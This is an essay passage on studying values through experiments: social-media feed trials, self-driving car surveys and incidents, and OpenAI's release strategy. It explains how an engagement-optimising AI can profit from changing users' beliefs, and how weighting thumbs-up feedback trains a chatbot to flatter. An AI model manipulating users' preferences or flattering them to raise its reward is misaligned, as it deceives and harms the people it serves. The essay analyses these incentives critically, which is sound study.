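The experiment measured the words people posted, not their feelings. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back cheerful news out of tact. Kramer and colleagues argue that people weren't simply imitating what they read, because hiding negative posts also made them write more positive words, but tact could explain that too.

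People also wrote less when they saw fewer emotional posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 percent fewer words than their control group. Facebook had wanted to know whether emotional posts were more engaging, and a company that measured engagement by word count would conclude that it should show more of them. A company worried about its users' moods might draw a different lesson from the same data, and the experiment could not settle which company was right.

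The experiment unintentionally raised a question about values, namely whether a company may alter people's feeds to study their emotions without telling them. The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers had worked on the study, had decided that its rules for research on people did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

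In July 2014, Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that had published the paper, responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma stood by the decision to publish and noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, the American regulation from which van de Poel took some of his conditions. But the journal's own policy was to follow that rule, and Verma was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

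Accepting a general policy tells people nothing about a particular experiment, and they cannot withdraw from one they have never heard of. This is true even if, as Facebook's defenders can say, the company filters every feed anyway, users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages, and no researcher read anyone's text. The small size of the effects is also a weak defence, because the paper itself argues that tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale, where they could mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The same reasoning applies to the possible harm.

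### Paying people to leave Facebook

Participants in a later experiment knew what they were agreeing to and were paid for it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users in the United States before the 2018 midterm elections and asked what payment they would need to stay off Facebook for four weeks. Among those who would accept less than $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts and compared them with the rest.

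People who deactivated their accounts spent less time online overall. They watched more television alone and saw more of their family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised. Their sense of well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations.

Afterwards they were free to return, but many used Facebook less than before. Several weeks later, their reported use of the mobile app was about 22 percent below the control group's. When asked again how much money they would need to stay off Facebook, they also named a lower amount than the control group. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual methods may overstate consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

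The first price was based on what people expected life without Facebook to be like, and the second on their experience of it. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to Dewey's ice-cream eater, who changed her preference after trying the alternative.

But the second price is not necessarily a better measure of how much people value Facebook. Four weeks away can break a habit, so people may want Facebook less only because they are no longer used to checking it. The first price could equally have reflected the strength of the habit. Researchers would need people's reasons as well as their prices to tell whether participants had learned something or just changed their routine. Even thoughtful participants may have overlooked some of what they lost, since people who know less about the news do not necessarily notice.

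### Engagement against what users say they want

A less drastic method is to keep people on the platform and ask them about individual posts. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

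This was an audit in which everyone judged both sets, so differences between people cannot explain the results. Participants were not assigned to live with different feeds, as they would be in a trial, so the study could not show how either feed affects people over months.

The algorithm's tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the reader's political opponents. After reading them, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's choices to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they reasoned that a company testing for retention would favour pleasant content. Readers did feel somewhat happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

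Overall, people said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. For political tweets, then, people's behaviour didn't match what they said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues next built a feed from stated preferences. They kept the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that the person had rated. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common as before.

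People may therefore want a feed that makes their own political side look good, even when they choose deliberately. In earlier research on Facebook, by contrast, ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the share from their own racial or religious group. In politics, choosing more slowly and carefully may not make people more open to the other side.

Milli and colleagues had only twenty tweets to choose from for each person, about half of them selected by an engagement-based algorithm. A platform choosing from thousands might find polite tweets from the other side that readers would welcome. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. This version works better only if hostility is bad, which the researchers assumed.

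### Feeds ranked for other aims

Outside researchers can also change what people see as they use a platform, but they need to build a browser extension, pay to run it and find users willing to install it. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that platforms increasingly restrict the alternatives, which are to work with the company or to collect data through its official channels.

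The largest such experiment so far ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, analysed 9,386 people who used an extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, as Twitter is now called. Chance assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

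- The first moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults, outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as a liberal figure taking a conservative position.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
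- The fifth added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings.

The main aim was to reduce affective polarisation, the tendency to like one's own party and dislike the other. Researchers measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100. Across the five alternative feeds, the gap between the two ratings shrank by 1.5 points. This gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year on average in the United States, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth. A broader index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

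That result would be weak on its own. Stray and colleagues had named ten outcomes in advance, and with ten independent outcomes there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one passes the usual statistical test by luck. Participants also leaned Democratic, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. An earlier experiment on X gives the result some support, since moving hostile political posts down the feed for ten days narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points. But polarisation did not change when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and researchers tested chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts and fewer like-minded sources. The workshop on ranking had also concluded that changes to a feed seldom shift attitudes by much.

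People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A feed could therefore serve another aim without losing engagement, at least on one platform. But the extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

At the same time, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from two feeds, one that added news and one that added posts that defied stereotypes. Both inserted posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that these posts may have displaced others that people valued. Well-being did not measurably change. Only the second feed, which showed fewer insults, clearly reduced polarisation without clearly worsening users' experience.

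The added news therefore left its readers less polarised but also less content, and whoever runs the platform has to weigh one effect against the other, as the school board did with marks and help. A narrower gap between people's feelings towards the two parties is also not obviously good in itself. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, and a loyal party member might regret feeling cooler towards their own side. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not abolish it, and acknowledge that designing feeds to shift attitudes raises serious ethical questions. Experts chose the aim and the algorithms. Participants agreed to take part, but the researchers did not ask them whether they wanted to become less polarised.

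### When a feed changes the preferences that score it

All these studies judge a feed by people's reactions to it, but the feed may change those reactions. Milli and colleagues describe a mild case in their own audit. People tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so over time the algorithm also shapes the chronological feed that served as the comparison.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) treat the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard model of an AI system that makes a series of decisions, a single reward function scores everything the system does. Carroll and colleagues instead let the person's "cognitive state", θ, vary. This state covers whatever affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the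 person from one θ to another.

The designer must then decide which θ should do the scoring. A system that learns from engagement usually scores each action by the person's state at that moment. If it acts *H* times, it maximises

R(action 1, θ at step 1) + R(action 2, θ at step 2) + … + R(action *H*, θ at step *H*).

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who does not believe in conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy posts, which turn him into a believer or keep him one, or it can leave him alone, in which case he returns to his original views. The scores are:

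| Who is judging | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Over *H* steps, the system scores 10*H* if it always leaves Bob alone. If it always shows him conspiracy posts, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, for a total of 100*H* − 200. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but the conspiracy posts score higher over three (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100). The original Bob would have given the ten steps of conspiracy posts a score of −1,000. Changing Bob's mind is the best way to raise the score, even though nobody told the system to do it.

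Judging everything by the preferences people had at the start doesn't fully solve this problem. If Bob had started as a believer, the system would have a reason to hold him to that belief even after he changed his mind. The rule also doesn't always protect people from a bad outcome. Carroll and colleagues adapt a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his initial preferences will keep urging him to write.

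Designers could instead make the system plan only a step or two ahead, which is too soon for it to benefit from changing Bob. But short planning favours clickbait, which gets clicks today and loses users' trust later. The length of an A/B test creates a similar problem. A test of a few days may miss the loss of trust, while a year-long test can detect it but may also reward a feed for making its users easier to please.

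Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either gives the system an incentive to influence people in unwelcome ways or makes it too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if the system did nothing. Under this objective, the system may never show Bob anything, because his two selves disagree so strongly.

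Manipulation and help can also have the same scores. Carroll and colleagues give exactly Bob's scores to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa while an AI trainer considers nudging her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana. The example expresses the earlier objection about getting used to a technology in mathematical form.

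Bob and Diana show that such an incentive can exist, but they don't show that any platform has acted on it. The field experiments suggest that feeds change political attitudes only slightly. They did not measure whether feeds change people's taste in posts, which would matter most for a system that learns from engagement.

### Which preferences are evidence of a value

Behavioural data has some advantages over surveys, because people misreport what they want. Someone may say they want serious news because they would like to be that sort of person, then scroll past it. People also answer carelessly when a survey asks the same questions about twenty tweets. Platforms let people state their wishes through controls over the ranking, but few use them. The expert workshop found that the choices people make with these controls agree well with surveys and with measures of quality.

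Behaviour is also cheap to record, and very large samples reveal effects that no participant could notice. With 155,000 people in each group, the standard error of a difference between two groups is

√(1/155,000 + 1/155,000) ≈ 0.0036 standard deviations,

so researchers can detect an effect of 0.01. With 200 pupils in each group, as in the invented tutor trial, the standard error is 0.1, nearly thirty times as large. No Facebook user could have reported writing one fewer positive word in a thousand.

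Some behaviour is also more deliberate. Lingering on a post takes no thought, while staying off Facebook for weeks after payments for doing so have stopped is closer to a decision. A platform that counted such decisions would still rely on revealed preference, but a better kind.

Even so, a trial should treat engagement mainly as evidence of what attracts people, which by Dewey's reasoning does not settle what is desirable. Stated preferences show which values people recognise and are willing to claim, but a quick yes or no to a tweet involves little more reflection than a click. Reflective judgement is arguably the best evidence about values, but these experiments collected very little of it. Allcott and colleagues came closest to collecting it, because their participants had lived with the alternative before naming a second price.

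Some researchers have tried to make the design of feeds more reflective. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people completed a questionnaire about their values, and an algorithm reranked tweets to match. In one test, 141 participants saw pairs of feeds and picked the one with more content reflecting a value they held. This shows whether software can find tweets that express a value such as tradition, but people who hold that value may not want to read about it all day. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imagined people with given values. They then suggested ways for platforms to show users which values a feed serves and let them change those values. The participants had thought about how what people want differs from what they click on, but they had not used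 the feeds they designed in daily life.

A trial could combine experience with reflection. Each participant might use two feeds for three months each, in random order, since Stray and colleagues report that users take about that long to adjust to a new ranking. The researchers would then show participants their own records, including the time they spent, how they had felt and what they had learned about the news, and ask which feed they would keep and why. They would ask again six months later. If participants still prefer the same feed after seeing how it affected them, that is better evidence of their values than the fact that they kept scrolling.

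Their answers would still be about their own feeds. A person can think hard about political content on social media and decide to see nothing more from the other party, as many of Milli and colleagues' participants might. How people regard their opponents also affects those opponents, who have no say in how other people's feeds are ranked.

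## Self-driving cars: a survey of imagined accidents and trials on public roads

Pedestrians have no say in how the driverless cars around them behave. Researchers and companies have found out what people want from these cars in two ways. One research team ran an online survey asking millions of people whom a car should kill if it could not save everyone, though most of them had never encountered a driverless car. Uber, Cruise and Waymo tested cars on public roads, which gave whole cities experience with them, but hardly anyone recorded what residents concluded from it.

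### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports what visitors chose on the Moral Machine, a website that researchers opened in June 2016. A visitor sees a car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The site adapts the trolley problem, in which philosophers ask whether someone should divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

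The accidents varied in nine ways at once. The groups could differ in species (people or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. They could be passengers or pedestrians, and pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally. Sparing a group could require the car to swerve or to stay on course. To separate these influences, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, which market researchers use to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. The computer picked the features largely at random, so when groups are compared on one feature, the effects of the others roughly cancel out over millions of decisions. For age, the difference between how often visitors spared the younger group and the older one was 0.49. Visitors had to spare one group or the other, so they chose the young about 75 percent of the time and the old about 25 percent.

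The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured women, athletes and executives, though less strongly. Visitors' own age, income, politics and religion made little difference to their answers, but the 130 countries with enough visitors fell into three clusters. In the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, people favoured the young much less. In the Southern cluster, mostly Latin America and places with French influence, the preferences for the young, women and the fit were stronger, and the preference for people over pets was weaker. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

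Awad and colleagues argue that self-driving cars will sometimes, if rarely, have to choose whom to spare, so society should agree on the principles first. They do not want a majority vote to decide those principles, but they argue that an expert solution is useless if the public rejects it and refuses to use the cars. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled out any distinction between victims by age. A government that adopts this rule should expect outrage the first time a car kills a child to spare an adult, and should be prepared to explain why it chose the rule.

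They also admit that their visitors chose to take part rather than being sampled, that real cars can't identify who is in the road or predict who will die with certainty, and that they ran the survey before driverless cars were common. They write that preferences may change once the victims are identifiable people, and that their data can serve as a baseline for measuring this change.

### Dilemmas as a way of finding values

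JafariNaimi (2017), in *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path*, objects to asking who should die in a driverless car accident. Supporters of these cars argue that they will prevent many accidents but not all deaths, so it is acceptable for an algorithm to decide who dies. In her own summary on the University of Washington's *Smart Cars/Moral Algorithms* page, JafariNaimi calls such trade-offs false binaries. She would start from concern for everyone who dies on the roads, including groups that are more vulnerable than others, and rethink how people get around and how cities are built.

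Before a Moral Machine visitor chooses between the two groups, somebody has already decided that a car is allowed to drive fast enough to kill on that street, that only two outcomes are possible, and that a person's age or job could be relevant. The visitor can only answer the question, not object to it, whereas in inquiry as Dewey described it, people state the problem themselves. JafariNaimi links her critique of moral algorithms to the idea of values as hypotheses, which she had helped introduce to designers.

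*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that researchers misuse philosophers' thought experiments when they treat them as tests that a machine could pass. Others think the dilemmas distract from more important choices. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, looks for those choices in the mathematics that the cars use to learn. Dario Cecchini, a researcher at NC State, would prefer to study everyday decisions, such as whether to speed, run a red light or pull over for an ambulance.

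A Moral Machine researcher replied, in an interview with Inside Science, that the trade-offs are real but statistical. A car that passes a cyclist has to choose how much room to leave. On any one trip the choice hardly matters, but over millions of trips it helps determine whether more cyclists or more passengers die. This is a good defence of asking how cars should distribute risk, but a weaker defence of this questionnaire, because visitors chose between certain deaths rather than small changes in risk.

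### Different questions, different answers

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the site had found a preference for unequal treatment because it didn't let visitors choose equal treatment. They randomly divided about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other group could also choose to treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7 percent chose to save women, while 97.9 percent of the second group chose equal treatment.

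Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. A car that treats children and the elderly equally could also be described as killing them indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study with 843 people in which the third option mentioned killing. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, but on half of the questions the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. On the lawfulness question, 53.1 percent now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law.

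Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After judging 13 accidents, 585,531 visitors had used sliders to show how much each feature should count, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. They still favoured people over pets, more lives, the young and the law-abiding. For gender and fitness, the most common answer was equal treatment. Visitors had tended to save executives in the accidents, but they put the slider for social status in the middle. Each slider started at a position that the site had estimated from the visitor's own choices, so the sliders are not a neutral check on those choices.

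Most people wanted cars to favour children over the elderly when choosing between imagined accidents, but about 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat the two equally when given that option. Awad and colleagues allow that people may hold inconsistent preferences that have not yet settled. If so, a larger sample would not resolve the inconsistency. Dewey would have expected such preferences from people who had never had to act on their answers or live with the results.

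### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes for the US government, published its findings in November 2019.

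The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. At 43 miles an hour, it was then more than 100 metres away, far enough to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never calculated that she was crossing the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crossing. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, because false alarms were making the car brake hard.

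The car could have avoided hitting Herzberg without harming anyone else, so the crash involved no dilemma. The one-second delay was still a moral choice, because engineers had weighed a smoother ride and fewer rear-end collisions against the chance of hitting someone. The Moral Machine included no questions about this kind of tradeoff.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. Its cars sometimes stopped in the middle of the road in confusing situations. The city's fire department recorded dozens of occasions on which driverless cars had blocked fire engines, entered emergency scenes or approached fire hoses. City officials asked the state to slow down, but in August 2023 California's utilities regulator allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour.

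On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The software misclassified this as a side collision, after which the car would normally pull over to clear the road. It did so, dragging her about six metres before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the dragging, but Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to show officials the video over a poor internet connection and had relied on it to reveal the dragging, which they did not mention. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors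 stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

### Waymo

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs driverless taxis in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In September 2026 Waymo published results from 270 million driverless miles in five of those areas. Its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death. Waymo puts the number of injury crashes avoided at 841, which implies about 185 for its cars and 1,025 for human drivers.

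The figures cover only urban roads mapped beforehand, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so we would expect them to kill only about three in 270 million miles, too few to conclude much from deaths alone. Still, the figures are strong evidence that the cars injure far fewer people on city streets.

Waymo's cars had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did, 86 percent fewer with cyclists and 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists. The differences could come from how the cars distribute risk among road users, which is the statistical trolley problem, or motorcycles may just be harder to avoid.

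Other complaints do not show up in crash figures. The federal road safety regulator is examining whether a software fix prevented Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. Waymo reported no collisions.

Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 after cars drove into closed construction zones, and resumed it later in the year. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then withdrew them from freeways everywhere. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo has since recalled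 all 4,488 of its cars twice, once for entering closed lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. For now, Waymo is addressing the closed-lane problem by keeping its cars off freeways.

### New facts, new meanings or new values

Most of what people learned from the trials on public roads was factual. Everyone already agreed that cars should stop for school buses and keep out of construction sites. People learned that self-driving cars sometimes did not, and that a fix could fail, without having to change their idea of safety.

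Driverless cars have also blocked fire engines. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will have few crashes, but it can delay a fire crew, and someone may die in a burning house without being counted in the car's safety statistics. Firefighters already knew that delay kills, but companies and regulators had mostly judged safety by the car's own collisions, and they had to widen that idea. In 2024 California passed a law that requires companies to move their cars out of an area when emergency services ask. Safety is an old value that is now applied more widely, which van de Poel and Kudina would call value dynamism. This shift may become lasting value change if regulators elsewhere start to judge driverless cars the same way.

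Honesty towards regulators is not a new value either, and people mainly learned that Cruise had fallen short of it. Cruise and the DMV disagreed slightly about what honesty required. Cruise's staff thought, or told themselves, that playing a video was enough, while the DMV held that a company testing on public roads has to say what went wrong. Most people would have agreed with the DMV before the accident.

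The debate over other road users comes closest to giving a value a new meaning. Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and participants in the Moral Machine judged whether such a person's life should count for less. In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that pedestrians could help by behaving more predictably. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They objected to the cameras, to more cars in the city and to being test subjects, and fewer crashes would not have resolved any of these objections. Their idea of a fair street included having a say in who uses it and who has to adapt. But Americans had much the same argument in the 1920s, when motoring groups promoted the word "jaywalker" to get pedestrians off the road. Self-driving cars, like Google Glass, may therefore have revived an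 old concern.

In October 2025 a Waymo car ran over KitKat, a nine-year-old cat well known in its San Francisco neighbourhood. Elon Musk commented that "many pets will be saved by autonomy" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Visitors to the Moral Machine had ranked pets far below people, but this accident involved no choice between a pet and a person. Residents were mourning a particular animal, and Musk's claim about other pets didn't address that loss. Awad and colleagues had predicted this kind of shift from abstract to identified victims, though they were thinking of people.

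None of these concerns was clearly a new value, perhaps partly because nobody was looking for one. Regulators collected crash reports and heard residents' views mainly through complaints, protests and public hearings. In polls by GrowSF, a local political group, support for driverless cars in San Francisco was about 44 percent in 2023 and 67 percent in 2025. Residents may have learned that Waymo's cars were safer than they had feared, or just got used to them.

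### Who learns and who decides

In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018), the British social scientist Jack Stilgoe asks who learns from these trials, what they learn and how. Carmakers often describe crashes and near misses as lessons for the software, which every car in the fleet then shares. Stilgoe calls for social learning as well, in which the public and its institutions find out what the technology is doing and what they want from it. Stilgoe's example is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry. A company can learn a great deal from such a crash without making most of it public.

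Uber's trial led to social learning only after Herzberg's death, when federal investigators published what the software had done. Arizona's governor had invited Uber in, and the people of Tempe had no vote on it. Stilgoe's book *Who's Driving Innovation?* (2020) opens with Herzberg's death, and Mollen cites it to show that research in real-world settings can harm people. That risk is one reason to ask how far anyone can consent to sharing a road with cars being tested.

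The Cruise case shows that trials on public roads are a fragile way to learn when the company holds the evidence. The DMV could not judge the accident properly until it had seen the whole video. City officials had the fire department's reports and could object, but they could not stop the cars because the state makes those decisions in California.

Waymo publishes its crash data and methods, so outsiders can check them, which is a large improvement. The DMV has also shown that it can still withdraw permission. It banned the cars from freeways six days after the Burlingame incident, although Waymo was by then a large business. Collingridge would have expected more resistance. It probably helped that the DMV could ban the cars from one kind of road and leave the rest of the service running, which disrupted Waymo and its passengers far less than a complete ban would have. Such bans work best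 for faults that somebody can film. They would not have helped with a setting like Uber's one-second delay, because nobody outside the company knew about it until someone had died.

Residents could help decide such settings. A city could ask people who have ridden in these cars, and people who have walked or cycled near them, how many needless hard stops they would accept for a smaller chance of a car hitting someone. Unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, they could answer from experience. The city could then change the setting, wait a few months and ask them again.

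## ChatGPT: what OpenAI learned by releasing models to the public

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, can change how it talks to hundreds of millions of people within a day or two and start counting their ratings at once. A city that changed how readily its driverless cars brake would have to wait months to hear what residents thought. OpenAI has also argued for years that developers and society learn about AI largely by using it, so its record gives some idea of how much an organisation can learn this way when it tries.

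### OpenAI's argument for early release

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for releasing weaker AI systems before artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so OpenAI thought it very hard to plan for AGI without real-world experience. If developers released weaker systems first, people could experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves and "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". Governments would also have time to regulate.

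That last claim is about values, and Dewey could have made it. The rest of the argument is about effects and organisation. OpenAI also said it would change its plans if releases began to do too much harm, for instance by helping malicious users or speeding up a race between developers.

By March 2025 OpenAI was more confident, writing that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is that gradual, each system resembles the next, and what people learn from one helps make the next one safe. But people may learn little about a strong system from using a weak one if AI improves in a sudden leap. The case for learning by release therefore depends partly on a forecast of gradual progress, and OpenAI itself called lessons from earlier models useful but not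 definitive.

In a document on safety and alignment, OpenAI gave GPT-2, its 2019 text generator, as an example of "outsized caution". According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, liked most of the document but accused the company of rewriting history. OpenAI had published GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, with a larger version each time. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports Brundage's view that this was already the step-by-step method the company now recommended. OpenAI first wrote that it had not released GPT-2, as quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, and later added the word "initially". Brundage's point implies that holding a model back for a while can be part of learning from its release.

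In 2026 OpenAI became more cautious about training and releasing models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) still said that no set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, but it recommended starting with limited, monitored use that the company can pause or reverse. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August the company slowed work on a new model until it had the right safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues certain kinds of advanced training. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* placed public release last, after research in a contained environment and use by the company's own staff.

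On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check. They did say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In 2023 OpenAI expected people to work out what they wanted by living with each new system, but Altman and Brockman now want them to decide at least some of it beforehand.

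The newer practice of having staff test a model before its release is plainly better for dangers such as cyberattacks, since they can find a security fault before criminals do. But staff are a poor substitute for the public in learning what people want from a chatbot.

### How people's choices train a chatbot

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had already used preference training to adjust its models towards answers that people rate highly. In its basic form the method works like this:

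1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one. The developer repeats this for many thousands of pairs.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score, r, that predicts these choices.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

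The reward model turns scores into predictions with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If both answers have the same score, the formula predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts 73 percent, and if A scores two points higher, 88 percent. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

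The score doesn't show why people chose as they did. A 73 percent majority for A could mean that everyone leans slightly towards it, or that about three quarters of people firmly want A and the rest firmly want B. The formula gives A the same one-point lead in both cases, even though it would be useful to know that two groups disagree about what makes a good answer.

Suppose a user with two months' savings asks ChatGPT what it thinks of their plan to leave a steady job and sell hand-painted umbrellas. ChatGPT could candidly advise trying a weekend market first, or it could flatter the user by calling the plan brave and urging them to hand in their notice tomorrow. Paid raters prefer the candid answer 73 percent of the time, so it scores 2 and the flattering answer scores 1.

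The developer now also counts the share of users who press the thumbs-up button below an answer. Half of the users who get the candid answer would press it, compared with 90 percent of those who get the flattering one. The developer multiplies this share by a weight of 3 and adds the result to the raters' score. All these numbers are invented.

| Answer | Raters' score | Share giving a thumbs-up | Combined score |
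|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Flattering | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7 |

The flattering answer now ranks higher, without anyone having to decide that flattery was good. The ranking changes at a weight of 2.5, where the extra thumbs-up ratings cancel the raters' one-point preference for the other answer.

A lead of 0.2 looks small, but training can magnify it. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the chatbot drifts far from how it wrote before, and a number β sets the size of that penalty. If both answers were equally likely at the start, fully optimising the combined score makes the flattering one more likely by a factor of

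exp((3.7 − 3.5) / β).

With β at 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, so the chatbot flatters in 88 percent of its answers. With the raters' scores alone, it would have flattered in about one of every 22,000.

A rater has no stake in the umbrella business, so they lose nothing when the chatbot is blunt. The user knows far more about the situation but wants good news, and gives feedback before finding out whether any umbrellas sell.

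### The update of April 2025

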